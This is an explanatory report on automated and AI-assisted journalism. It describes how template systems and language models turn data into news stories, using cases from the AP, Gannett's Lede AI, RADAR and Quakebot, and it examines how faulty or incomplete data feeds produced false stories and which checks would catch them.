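# Automated Journalism and Data-Driven News Stories: How They Are Made, Where They Go Wrong and Who Checks Them

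## What automated journalism is and how a story gets from data to reader

Automated journalism is the use of software to write news. By the usual definition, given in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism*, the software generates stories without human intervention once someone has programmed it. *Automated Journalism 2.0* notes that researchers have also called this "algorithmic journalism" and "robot journalism". The best-documented subjects are sports results and company earnings, since newsrooms receive both as tables of figures that a program can turn into sentences.

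That definition dates from 2016 and suits programs that fill gaps in prewritten text. Some newsrooms now have a program draft a story and an editor read it before publication. Under a wider definition that covers both practices, an automated story is a news text worded by software, whether or not a person checks it before publication. An AI-assisted story is one that a journalist is responsible for but an AI tool helped to research, draft, summarise or edit.

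### One match, three stories

Take an invented football match. At the final whistle a data supplier sends the newsroom this record:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Home team | Northbridge Town |
| Away team | Ashford Rovers |
| Score | 2–1 |
| Goals | Okafor (Northbridge) 23 min; Reid (Ashford) 61 min; Okafor (Northbridge) 88 min |
| Red card | Lund (Ashford) 74 min |

In structured data, each fact in a record has its own named field, so a program can fetch a score without reading a sentence. A data feed is a steady stream of such records from a supplier.

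The oldest way to turn the record into a story is to fill in a template. The template is prewritten text with gaps for data, and rules select which sentences appear. For example, a rule might add "with a late goal from" and the scorer's name if the winning goal came after the 85th minute. The program would then produce "Northbridge Town beat Ashford Rovers 2–1 with a late goal from Okafor." Every word comes either from the record or from the person who wrote the template. The sentence is dull, but it is true if the record and the rule are right.

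A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Given the same record and an instruction to write a match report, it might produce: "Ten-man Ashford were two minutes from a point when Okafor headed in a second goal of the afternoon." This is livelier, and the record supports most of it, including Ashford's ten men and Okafor's second goal. But the record gives only the scorer and the minute, with no kick-off time, so it doesn't support "headed" or "afternoon". The model is likely to predict both words because they are common in match reports. A statement by a language model that its source material does not support is called a hallucination, even if the statement happens to be true.

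For the third version, a reporter goes to the match and writes 600 words, including Lund's protest at the red card and the manager's remark that Okafor is about to leave the club. An AI tool then condenses the article into three bullet points for the top of the page, which makes this an AI-assisted story. The bullet points could contain a hallucination, but an editor can check them against the article in about a minute.

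Newsrooms fall at different points along this range. In December 2025 Business Insider began a pilot of AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk", according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. The stories cover subjects from obituaries of chief executives to the latest Powerball jackpot, and human editors oversee them. Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses AI to draft articles. Its editor said an applicant withdrew from a fellowship there after learning that the job involved an AI writing tool and no writing, according to the Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*. The New York Times lets its staff use AI to brainstorm headlines for search engines but not to write articles. Zach Seward, its editorial director of AI initiatives, described the published article to TheWrap as a "red line".

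The two definitions overlap when a reporter gathers the facts, a model drafts the text and the reporter answers for the result. The story counts as automated because a model drafted it, and as AI-assisted because a reporter is responsible for it. For such a story, knowing who did each step matters more than choosing between the two terms.

### From source to correction

*Breaking the News?* (Mattis and de Vreese, 2025) reviews research on generative AI in journalism and sorts it by four stages of news work: gathering, production, verification and dissemination. Tracing an error to its origin requires dividing the work into more steps. Every automated or AI-assisted story starts with a source. People or software extract facts from it, choose the ones that matter and put them into words. The story is then published, with or without a check, and corrected if necessary.

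The source may be a data feed, a court document, an interview, another news story or statistics that a parent enters on a phone. *Algorithmic Authors*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a Little League website in Sonoma County, California, published recaps of children's baseball games in 2015. Someone entered the game statistics in a mobile app, and a program called Quill, from the Chicago company Narrative Science, turned them into prose. If that person credited a strikeout to the wrong child, the story would repeat the error.

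Structured data needs almost no extraction, because the supplier has already put each fact in its field. With ordinary prose, extraction can be the hardest step. Suppose the only source for the Northbridge match is a sentence in another newspaper: "Okafor's double sank Rovers." A program first has to find the entities, meaning the people, organisations, places or other things that a text names. It has to identify which Okafor this is and which of the many clubs called Rovers. Then it has to work out that "double" means two goals and "sank" means Rovers lost. Narrative Science had taken a small step in this direction by 2015, with software that could analyse another outlet's headline about an executive's hiring or firing and relate it to later movements in the share price. But scanning headlines for keywords was still far from understanding interpretive journalism, according to an article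 in Communications of the ACM. The article added that any text source is harder to check than structured data, because an editor can look up a share price but has to judge a human source's reliability and motives.

Choosing what matters is a separate task from writing it up. Kris Hammond, the Northwestern University computer scientist who co-founded Narrative Science, gave the example of a game in which one team took the lead and pounded the other, which is a different story from a close finish even if the data has the same fields. The choice can draw on more than one game. Nieman Reports described an early machine-written story that suggested, from the statistics, that a pitcher might be coming out of a slump. The value of that inference depends on how many earlier games the program had to compare.

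Wording can introduce its own errors. James Kotecki of Automated Insights, which makes the story-writing program Wordsmith, warned that changing one word, adding an adjective or moving words around can make a correct sentence false. A program that always writes "beat" is safe but monotonous. To alternate between "beat", "edged" and "thrashed", it needs a rule for when each verb is accurate.

Checking is the stage that varies most. Sometimes a journalist or editor reads the story before publication, but some systems publish stories without anyone reading each one first. For the 2016 US presidential election, researchers and the German company AX Semantics built a system that automatically collected election forecasts, generated articles from them and published the articles online. It produced nearly 22,000 articles in English and German, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational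 Campaign Coverage*. At that volume, people can check the data, the templates and a sample of the output, but can hardly check every article.

The newsroom publishes the text in many places at once. Wordsmith, for instance, could turn one set of data into a news story, a headline, a bullet-point summary and a tweet. If the league later awards Okafor's first goal to a teammate, the newsroom has to correct the record, regenerate the story and replace every published version.

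### From box scores to language models

The techniques behind template stories go back decades, but their use in news took off around 2010. At Northwestern, Hammond and a colleague, Larry Birnbaum, supervised a student project called StatsMonkey, which generated stories about college sports from game data. The company Narrative Science grew out of that work in 2010. One of its early customers was the Big Ten Network, a college sports channel. Scorekeepers emailed their data to Narrative Science, and a story appeared online within minutes. The selling point was coverage that nobody was paying reporters to provide. Northwestern's student newspaper, for example, reported on only about a quarter of the baseball season's games. Hammond saw the same gap in business news, where journalists covered about 350 of the 6,000 publicly held companies in the United States, according to Nieman Reports.

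The big news agencies followed, and in 2014 the Associated Press announced that automation would eventually produce most of its stories on US company earnings. By 2015 Automated Insights had generated more than a billion texts, including car descriptions and fantasy football recaps as well as news. Mattis and de Vreese observe that automation stayed largely within such structured formats for the rest of the decade.

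Language models removed that limit because they can work from ordinary prose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and newsrooms soon tried it. In 2023 researchers at the London School of Economics surveyed workers at more than 100 news organisations. *Newsroom AI Poses Opportunities, Challenges* reports that 85% of respondents had experimented with generative AI, but that figure doesn't show how many now use it routinely.

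### What newsrooms use AI for in 2026

Newsrooms mostly use AI for work that surrounds the writing. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey of newsrooms, gathered responses from 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April. Of those that answered the question on daily production, 78% used AI for transcription and translation. For other kinds of work, the share was typically between 21% and 40%. Drafting, story ideas and image generation were among the slowest uses to catch on, which Lambertini and colleagues attribute to the risk that readers will see mistakes there and blame the journalist. AI working largely on its own was rare, at 10% for transcription and translation and 4% or less for everything else.

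These figures need some care because the organisers recruited respondents by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, most respondents were senior editors or executives, and 43% of the newsrooms were in Europe. Mayhew (2026) mentions in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* that FT Strategies, one of the two organisers, also sells advice on AI to media companies.

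For a task-by-task picture from a more representative sample, it is necessary to go back to late 2024. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* covers 1,004 journalists, with AI defined broadly enough to include rule-based automation. The shares who used it at least once a month were:

| Task | UK journalists, August–November 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Transcription and captioning | 49% |
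| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking and copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Headlines and other parts of articles | 16% |
| Ideas and brainstorming | 16% |
| Fact-checking and verification | 12% |
| First drafts of articles | 10% |

The order of tasks is different in more recent figures, though these come from a different mix of countries and group the tasks differently. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by the public relations firm Cision, the leading uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%) and transcribing or summarising interviews and audio (41%). Abramo (2026) reports in *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* that only 21% used no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier.

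Estimates of how many journalists use AI also vary. The media database company Muck Rack put the share at 82% in 2026, according to Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade*, while Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* gives 54% for 803 journalists in Australia. Question wording may explain some of the gap. Muck Rack asked about a list of named tools, and the Reuters Institute found that its own respondents reported more use after seeing a list of specific tasks than when asked in general terms.

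*A Field Report*, from Arizona State University's Cronkite School, seems to show the opposite for drafting. It catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025, and drafting is among the most common uses, along with summarising, transcription, translation and workflow automation. But the catalogue counts tools that organisations built and made public, and a newsroom can have a drafting tool that few of its journalists use.

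These tasks are best considered separately because they go wrong in different ways. A faulty transcript can misquote someone. Translation should not change the facts, so the risk is a mistranslated term or name. When software is used for research, a false fact can reach the reader even if none of the software's wording does. A headline has to compress a story into one line, and many people read nothing else. A summary can mislead by what it leaves out, even when every sentence is true. Drafting leaves the most to the software, which may choose the facts, their order and the words.

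### Questions for editors and readers

An editor who receives the model's report on the Northbridge match has to check each statement against the record, which is how they find the error in "headed". It is harder to establish whether the report is complete. Suppose the referee stopped play for twenty minutes because a spectator had collapsed. The feed has no field for that, so the template story describes an ordinary 2–1 win without stating anything false. Only someone who was there, or who phoned someone who was, can add the stoppage. The editor also needs to know who checked the story and against what, because a colleague who read it only for style will not have caught the header. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of UK journalists said their main outlet had rules or guidelines on human oversight of AI.

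Readers want to know who wrote a story and whether they can rely on it, but the text seldom tells them. Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans think it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether text, pictures and videos are AI-generated, while 12% are extremely or very confident that they can. Some outlets attach a disclosure label, a note or byline that tells readers AI was used. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that across nine countries, an average of 24% of people had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. A label gives readers some information about who wrote a story, but not about whether anyone compared Okafor's header with the match record.

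## How rules and templates turn data into stories

A template system takes every record through the same steps. It reads the fields, computes further facts from them, classifies the event, picks the sentences written for that type of event, fills in the blanks and publishes the result. People have to write those sentences in advance and also decide what counts as a late goal or a heavy defeat, which a reporter would normally judge on the day.

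### The Northbridge match, rule by rule

The record of Northbridge Town's invented 2–1 win over Ashford Rovers has three goals and a red card, with the minute of each. It has no field for who was ahead when, so the program has to replay the match. It starts at 0–0 and adds the goals in order: 1–0 after 23 minutes, 1–1 after 61 and 2–1 after 88. From that sequence it can compute several derived facts:

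- The margin is 2 − 1 = 1 goal.
- The winner never trailed.
- The lead never passed from one team to the other, because Ashford only drew level.
- The deciding goal, which put the winner ahead for good, was Okafor's in the 88th minute.
- Ashford had 11 − 1 = 10 players on the pitch at that moment.

The program then assigns the match to a scenario, a type of match with its own prewritten opening. It checks the scenarios in order and uses the first one that fits.

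| Order | Scenario | Condition | Northbridge v Ashford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Draw | Margin is 0 | No |
| 2 | Comeback | Winner trailed at some point | No |
| 3 | Late winner | Margin is 1 and deciding goal came after the 85th minute | Yes |
| 4 | Heavy defeat | Margin is 4 or more | Not tested |
| 5 | Ordinary win | Any other match | Not tested |

The order of the rows is an editorial decision. If Ashford had scored first and Northbridge had replied in the 70th and 88th minutes, the match would count as both a comeback and a late win. The program would use the comeback because its row comes first. An editor who thought the late goal was the better story would swap the two rows.

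Next come the sentences, with capitals marking the gaps:

1. For a late winner, open with "WINNER beat LOSER SCORE with a late goal from DECIDER."
2. If the same player scored the first goal, add "DECIDER had also opened the scoring in the MINUTE minute."
3. If the loser equalised, extend that sentence with "before EQUALISER levelled for LOSER in the MINUTE."
4. If the loser had a player sent off before the deciding goal, add "LOSER had been down to NUMBER men since PLAYER's red card in the MINUTE minute."

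All four rules apply here, and the finished paragraph is:

> Northbridge Town beat Ashford Rovers 2–1 with a late goal from Okafor. Okafor had also opened the scoring in the 23rd minute, before Reid levelled for Ashford in the 61st. Ashford had been down to ten men since Lund's red card in the 74th minute.

The program also needs rules for filling the gaps in a template. It has to turn 23 into "23rd" and 61 into "61st", but 11 into "11th". It needs a short name for each club, such as "Ashford" for "Ashford Rovers". If an Ashford defender had scored an own goal in the 88th minute, the opening sentence would have credited Northbridge's win to a late goal from an Ashford player. To avoid a false story, someone has to foresee that case and write another sentence for it.

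### Company earnings at the Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP) has run the best-known system of this kind since 2014. *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015) quotes a Nieman Reports account of how three organisations share the work. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research collect the figures AP wants from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases, and put them into a custom data feed. Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, assembles the stories. Its rules come partly from AP editors, including Philana Patterson, then an assistant business editor.

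The hardest job for AP's editors was specifying exact ranges for Wordsmith in which the gap between a company's actual and expected earnings is large or small. A business reporter has only a rough idea of when a company has done far better or worse than analysts expected. The size of the gap affects the choice of words, the structure of the story and whether a disappointing result goes into the headline.

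Some of the rules become visible when several stories are side by side. AP's *AT&T* (2026) covers the phone company's first quarter, AP (2026) covers its second, and AP's *Lowe's* (2025) covers a home improvement chain. In all three stories earnings per share beat the forecast, but revenue did so in only one:

| Results | Revenue | Analysts' forecast | Wording in the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
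| AT&T, first quarter of 2026 | $31.51 billion | $31.19 billion | "also beating Street forecasts" |
| AT&T, second quarter of 2026 | $31.56 billion | $32.04 billion | "which missed Street forecasts" |
| Lowe's, third fiscal quarter of 2025 | $20.81 billion | Not given | "which matched Street forecasts" |

The word "also" is correct only if earnings and revenue both beat their forecasts, so the template has to check both comparisons before using it. The Lowe's story leaves out the revenue forecast, presumably because it would repeat the same number. Losses need their own wording. A 2016 story on the snack maker Inventure Foods, which Simmons (2017) reprints, reports "a loss of 13 cents" per share where analysts had expected earnings of 3 cents.

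The program applies patterns literally, which can produce small errors. AP's stories often identify a company by its location, as in "the Dallas-based company", and this works for ordinary place names. But AP's *Sterling Infrastructure* (2025) is about a company based in The Woodlands, Texas, and calls it "the The Woodlands, Texas-based company". The error won't mislead readers, but it will recur every quarter until someone adds an exception.

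A story can also be correct and still leave out what matters most. In July 2026 AP's *Alphabet* (2026) reported that Google's parent company had made a quarterly profit of $112.19 billion on revenue of $119.8 billion. Profit per share was $9.11 and analysts had expected $2.88, so the results "topped Wall Street expectations". AP had used the same phrase in April, when AT&T beat its forecast by two cents. A business reporter who saw a profit equal to 94% of revenue would want to know where it came from. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) attributes the jump to a rise in the value of assets the company held. AP's story doesn't mention those gains or give an adjusted figure, although its AT&T and Lowe's stories do give one. Analysts usually exclude such one-off gains from their forecasts, so the $2.88 probably leaves out gains that the $9.11 includes.

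### Output, time and errors

Before automation, AP's reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter, largely by rewriting information from companies. AP planned to offer up to 4,400 automated stories of 150 to 300 words each, according to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. AP's journalists would check every story at first and later only a sample. The first stories appeared in mid-July 2014. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, said that some ran exactly as Automated Insights filed them and that others had "bugs here and there", according to Beaujon's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. That October, AP began sending out stories without a person reading each one first.

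By 2015 the system was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, Patterson told Talking Biz News. By 2017 the number was over 3,700, many of them about very small companies that had received little coverage before. According to Nieman Lab, the templates and data feeds still needed regular maintenance because basic company information changed from quarter to quarter, and journalists had to watch for errors in published stories.

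AP estimates that automation freed 20% of the time its staff had spent on earnings reports, which is a much smaller share of the business desk's whole week. AP still planned to cover earnings and wanted reporters to spend the time on what the figures meant and what executives said in calls with investors, so the saving may look modest beside the tenfold rise in output.

The claims about accuracy come from the organisations that built and used the system. Patterson said testing had exposed "a fair number of errors", which AP, Zacks and Automated Insights then fixed. Afterwards, Patterson said, mistakes were rare and nearly always began with a wrongly entered number, and AP made far fewer errors than when its staff wrote the reports by hand. Automated Insights repeats the claim about fewer errors in its marketing and credits it to AP, which was both a customer and an investor. The claim is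 plausible, since a program does not mistype figures when copying them, but it will also copy misleading ones, as in AP's 2015 story on Netflix, which did not allow for a share split.

### What the stories did to share trading

AP's expansion let researchers test whether investors acted on these stories. Researchers normally struggle to tell whether investors are responding to an article or to the event it reports. But AP added companies in stages from October 2014 because automation had made the stories cheap to produce, not because the companies had become more newsworthy. The accounting researchers Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu could therefore compare companies that had started to receive automated stories with companies that had not.

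The Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist* describes a published study of 2,268 companies from early 2012 to late 2015, with a median market value of $250 million. When an automated story followed an earnings announcement, abnormal trading volume (trading beyond a share's usual level) rose by 11% on average. Market depth also increased, so investors could trade more shares without moving the price.

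The stories appeared a few hours after each company's press release and used only public information. Professional traders already had the numbers by then, and the researchers found no effect on how quickly share prices adjusted to the news. They infer from the pattern of trades that the extra trading came mostly from private investors, but Blankespoor told Simmons, "We can't see who's reading these things". If they are right, accuracy matters most for the smallest companies, where an automated story may be the only article a private investor sees.

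### Baseball, and what AP automates now

Minor league baseball suited the same method because the games produce detailed statistics and few reporters attend them. In June 2016 AP announced automated reports on more than 10,000 games a year, involving 142 teams in 13 leagues (Mullin, 2016). MLB Advanced Media, the minor leagues' official statistician, supplied the data, and Wordsmith generated the text. AP's baseball reporters and editors had helped configure the software. AP had routinely covered some of these games until 2006, so the automated reports partly restored a lapsed service. AP told sports editors that each recap would run about 150 to 225 words and end with a note on automation.

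In 2015, AP hired its first automation editor and announced automated stories about college games. It later added previews of more than 5,000 regular-season games, according to Automated Insights. These stories come from templates, unlike ESPN's more recent recaps, which a language model writes.

The earnings stories were still running in July 2026, with a closing note that credits Automated Insights and Zacks. AP also lists previews and recaps of some sports among its uses of automation. According to AP's page on AI, one local news project uses software to write up public safety incidents in the publishing system of the Brainerd Dispatch, a Minnesota newspaper, and another turns National Weather Service data into Spanish-language weather alerts for a newspaper in Puerto Rico.

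AP staff disagree about whether the agency should go further and have language models write reported stories. *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) published internal messages in which Aimee Rinehart, AP's senior product manager for AI, suggested that reporters could collect quotes and have a model write the article. One reporter called the disdain for human writing "insulting and abhorrent". AP replied that the exchange did not reflect its overall position and named translation, summaries, transcription and content tagging as uses its standards allow.

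### Lede AI and Gannett

The most public failure of template stories began at Richland Source, a local news organisation in Ohio with a newsroom of ten people. It had one full-time sports reporter to cover well over 20 high schools. Jay Allred, who runs the company that owns Richland Source, co-founded Lede AI, which makes software for reporting high school sports. He gave a full account of the failure in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*.

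Lede AI took its results from ScoreStream, a service that collects scores, often from fans at the game. The software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a close game, overtime, a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, then filled in the variables in a prewritten template for that scenario. Lede AI's Allred said one person had written all the text in the database and two others had checked it. Allred also said the stories were accurate as long as the data was, and that the data was "very accurate". Both are the vendor's claims, and the accuracy of the data depends on scores that often come from fans.

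At Richland Source, reporters attended the main games and Lede AI wrote briefs on several others. The editor on duty could then phone coaches and add to a brief. The byline was "Otto Newsdesk", whose profile identified it as an AI tool, and each article had a feedback form. Allred said readers generally understood what they were getting, though they often asked for player names and photographs.

In mid-August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, started using Lede AI in six or seven major markets. One of its papers, the Columbus Dispatch, published a football recap on August 18 that readers mocked for its robotic style, missing player names and the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind", according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). The first sentence of a soccer report the next day gave the schools and the 2–1 score correctly,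 but had the labels of empty fields, in capitals and brackets, where the teams' mascots belonged.

The two faults had different causes. Allred said the custom code Lede AI wrote for Gannett had bugs because a small company was rushing to get ready for a very large customer. Those bugs left the mascot fields unfilled and made some stories open with two paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words. The "close encounter" line was unrelated to the new code. A person had written it, and the software had used it for years. Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Allred, found more than 140 articles from 2023 on Richland Source with that phrase or a similar one, including 50 with "close encounter of the winning kind" in the headline.

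The phrase had been just as odd in Ohio, but it drew national attention only when several large newspapers published it within days. Gannett paused the project indefinitely. Axios asked whether Gannett's newsrooms had reviewed the recaps before publication and got no answer, although the Dispatch's own principles required journalists to verify AI-generated content. Lede AI deleted the mocked phrases from its database, which Allred said was "as simple as taking them out".

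### Local stories from national datasets

A template can turn a national dataset into hundreds of stories at once, because each row may describe a different town, while a match or an earnings report yields one story at a time. The Press Association, a British news agency, worked with Urbs Media to build a service on that principle called RADAR, short for "Reporters And Data And Robots".

A journalist finds a dataset, does some reporting for background and national context, and writes it all into a template. Software then adapts parts of the text to each area. One data journalist could write two templates a week and get about 200 local stories from each, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Subjects included vacant homes, pupil absence, stalking offences and opioid prescriptions.

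Suppose the row for a district called Northbridge shows 380 vacant homes last year and 412 this year. The program subtracts one from the other to get 32, divides by 380 and writes that the number "rose by 8%". A negative result would select "fell by", and zero would select "did not change". Percentages are a poor guide when the numbers are small. If stalking offences in a district went from two to four, they rose by 100%, and a headline about offences doubling would alarm people over two more cases. A careful journalist adds a rule that leaves out the percentage when the count is below a set minimum.

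RADAR's output has varied, and it fell short of the first ambition:

- The original plan, which Google helped to fund, was for some 30,000 stories a month, according to the Google News Initiative's *RADAR (Round 3)*.
- A closed pilot began in late November 2017 with 35 regional titles. In June 2018 the service opened to more than 1,000 titles for a three-month trial, as Tobitt (2018), in *Press Association trial of 'robot-written' story service now open*, reported.
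- For that summer PA Media Group planned 15 templates a week with around 250 versions of each, or close to 4,000 items a week.
- As a paid service, RADAR produced around 8,000 stories a month for 391 areas, according to Verdict.
- About five years after the launch the figure was around 150,000 a year, or 12,500 a month, according to RTS's *AI*, an account of a Royal Television Society discussion.

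That last figure is the most recent one available, and it is unclear whether RADAR still works at that scale in 2026.

The number of stories supplied is also a poor guide to how newspapers used them. RADAR's editor-in-chief, Gary Rogers, told the Columbia Journalism Review that an audit of October 2018 found that print publications had reworked about half of the stories and online publications about one in five. Some local editors treated a story as a lead and did more reporting. Online publications seem to have run most stories much as RADAR wrote them, so any mistake in a template would have reached readers in many towns.

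### Approving every sentence in advance

The main advantage of templates is that editors and lawyers can read every sentence before any story exists. This isn't possible with a language model, because nobody knows its exact words until it has produced them. *AI-powered journalism* reports that Anya Belz, a computer scientist at the University of Brighton, advises human editors to check automatically generated news for errors and missing context. The article adds that a final check is less necessary for services like RADAR, because people make the templates.

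An editor can approve the wording of every sentence in a template without having approved every story it can produce. If a template has five positions and four possible sentences for each, the editor has 5 × 4 = 20 sentences to read, but the program can combine them into 4⁵ = 1,024 different stories. Many faults appear only when sentences are combined with each other or with the data. Each of Gannett's duplicate opening paragraphs was presumably fine by itself. Similarly, "The CITY-based company" works until the city is The Woodlands, when it becomes "The The Woodlands-based company".

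Newsrooms can find many of these faults by running old records through the system and reading the stories it produces, especially for unusual cases such as own goals, ties and losses. A simple program can also hold back any story that still contains an unfilled field, which would have stopped the Worthington soccer report. AP's journalists read every story for roughly the first three months and found bugs. Similar checking at Gannett would probably have caught the missing mascots within a day.

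Such care is worthwhile because templates repeat mistakes. A reporter who misunderstands a percentage gets one story wrong, but the same misunderstanding in a RADAR template could affect stories about up to 391 areas. Correcting a rule fixes every later story, but not the copies that newspapers have already published. The harm also depends on the subject. An awkward phrase in 140 sports recaps is embarrassing, whereas a rule that confused an arrest with a conviction would libel a different person each time. Allred told On the Media that real harm could have followed if Lede AI had been writing arrest reports.

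## What happens when the data are wrong or incomplete

A template can produce a false story even when all its sentences and rules are correct, because the program relies only on the data feed. A number in the feed may be wrong, or its meaning may have changed since someone wrote the rule. Sometimes every number is right, but the feed has no field for the fact that explains them.

### The Netflix share split

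In July 2015 Netflix split its shares seven for one. Shareholders received six extra shares for each one they held, so each share was worth about a seventh as much and nobody gained or lost money. Netflix (2015) announced on June 23 that trading at the new price would begin on July 15. The company published its second-quarter results that same day, and AP's automated story about them contained two serious errors.

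The first was the sentence "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", which Business Insider's *Humans* reprinted. The price had in fact doubled. If P is the price in January, the error works like this:

- By mid-July the price had doubled to 2P.
- After the split, each new share traded at 2P ÷ 7, or about 0.286P.
- Set against the old January price, that looks like a fall of 1 − 0.286 = 0.714, or 71%.
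- The correct sum divides the January price by seven too. (2P ÷ 7) ÷ (P ÷ 7) = 2, so the price had doubled.

The second error was the headline's claim that Netflix had missed Wall Street forecasts. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, AP had compared a profit of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents, which was probably per old share. Dividing 32 cents by seven to adjust for the split gives between 4 and 5 cents. Other outlets reported a forecast of 4 cents, which Netflix had beaten. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC both carried AP's version.

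Lou Ferrara of AP told Splinter that day that the agency did not yet know the cause. If the software had pulled in the wrong numbers, he said, it would be "no different than when ...". AP reporter Michael Liedtke got the date of the same split wrong that day. His story on the results placed it in the previous week, and *Correction* gives the right day. The rest of the corrected story reports that the company's shares had more than doubled that year and that its earnings were two cents above forecast.

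One pair of stories can't show whether people or programs make more mistakes, but these two mistakes did very different damage. The reporter got a date wrong, while the software reported a good quarter as a bad one. Until someone fixed the data or the rule, it would presumably have made the same mistake with any other company that split its shares. Liedtke also took the forecast from FactSet, so one AP story had the right figure while the other had the wrong one.

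Diakopoulos (2019) reports in *Automated Content Production* that the remedy was to have an editor on AP's breaking news desk keep track of share splits and headquarters moves, which takes about two hours a month.

### An earthquake from 1925

The Los Angeles Times has a program called Quakebot that writes up earthquakes. When the US Geological Survey (USGS) sends out an alert about a quake above a certain size, Quakebot puts the data into a prewritten template, as LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* explains. On June 21, 2017 the chain of events was as follows:

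1. A seismologist in Santa Barbara had told the USGS that its database gave the wrong location for the city's 1925 earthquake, which killed 13 people.
2. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered the corrected location.
3. The notification software misread the year. Caltech's Egill Hauksson blamed its use of Unix time, which stores a date as a number of seconds before or after the start of 1970. The year 1925 "wrapped around in the software and became 2025", Hauksson said, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California*.
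4. The software treated the record as a new earthquake. At 4:49 pm it emailed subscribers an alert for a magnitude 6.8 quake dated June 29, 2025.
5. Quakebot turned the alert into an article, and the Times published it and tweeted about it.
6. The USGS announced the error on Twitter and then by email. The Times retracted the article almost at once.

The new location was right, Quakebot's template worked as designed, and the magnitude was believable, since the 1994 Northridge earthquake had measured 6.7. But the date was eight years in the future. BBC News' *California earthquake alarm sounded* says this is why few other news organisations reacted directly to the alert. Other clues were that nobody on Twitter reported feeling a quake that millions should have felt, and that it never appeared on the USGS website, according to Associated Press' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. USGS alerts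 of this kind also carry a notice that no seismologist has reviewed them.

### The Sacramento Bee's bots

Most false alerts are harder to spot. On the evening of March 23, 2026, the USGS system issued several alerts for earthquakes in Northern California that never happened. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), their magnitudes ranged from 3.2 to 3.8, which is ordinary for California. The Sacramento Bee's "CA Earthquake Bot" turned some of them into articles. The USGS soon deleted the quakes from its site, but SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found that several of the Bee's articles were still online three days later, with links to the deleted pages.

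In the same week, the Bee's wildfire bot reported a nonexistent 500-acre fire in Ventura County, in Southern California. The Bee blamed "a system error from data provided by the National Interagency Fire Center". Hoodline, a local news site that had repeated the Bee's report, had to publish a *Correction* (2026). It cites an official at Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, who said the bot had taken an incident in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and placed it in California as the "Santa Fire". SFist suggested that the source was a different fire, in Valencia County, New Mexico.

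### When every figure is right

Telaria, a small US video advertising company, had to restate part of its revenue in February 2016, recalculating figures it had already published. An AP story then reported a 30% fall in revenue. Andrew Posen, Telaria's head of investor relations, said the story wasn't incorrect but "wasn't an apples-to-apples comparison". The shares dropped by 15%, and Posen had to explain to the board what had happened. Roush (2018) quotes this account from IR Magazine in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*.

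Posen's job was to defend the company to investors, and the shares may have fallen for other reasons. Still, the account is plausible, because Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu found that AP's automated stories increased trading in small companies' shares.

A change in how a company reports revenue can make an automated story misleading. Suppose a company sells $100 million of advertising and passes on $35 million of it to the websites that carry the adverts. It can report gross revenue of $100 million or net revenue of $65 million. If it reports the gross figure one year and a net figure of $70 million the next, a template will produce a story about a 30% fall in revenue, even though net revenue rose by nearly 8%, from $65 million to $70 million.

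Mergers can have the opposite effect, making a decline look like growth. A company with revenue of $200 million buys one with $100 million and reports $290 million a year later. The template produces a story about a 45% rise, although the combined revenue of the two businesses has fallen by 3%.

The article Roush quotes also lists "non-GAAP" figures as a common source of trouble. GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, is the standard set of US accounting rules. Companies often publish a second, non-GAAP profit figure that leaves out items they consider unusual, such as the cost of closing a factory. If the feed pairs a profit under the standard rules with a forecast for the adjusted figure, the program will report that the company beat or missed the forecast, though the comparison means little. AP's story on Alphabet in July 2026 was probably such a case.

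In all these examples, as with Netflix, the program compares two numbers that measure different things. A share split is the easiest to correct because it always means dividing by a known number. After a restatement or a merger, someone has to find last year's figure on the new basis, and the feed may not include it.

### Which checks would have worked

Newsrooms can test a record before the program writes anything. The table applies four such checks to the cases above.

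| Check | Netflix | 1925 earthquake | March 2026 earthquakes | Ventura County fire | Telaria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible range | Only with a limit below 71% | No | No | No | Only with a limit below 30% |
| Dates | Yes, with a list of coming splits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second source | Yes | Yes | After a wait | Yes | Not for the revenue figure alone |
| Hold unusual events for an editor | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the feed marks restatements |

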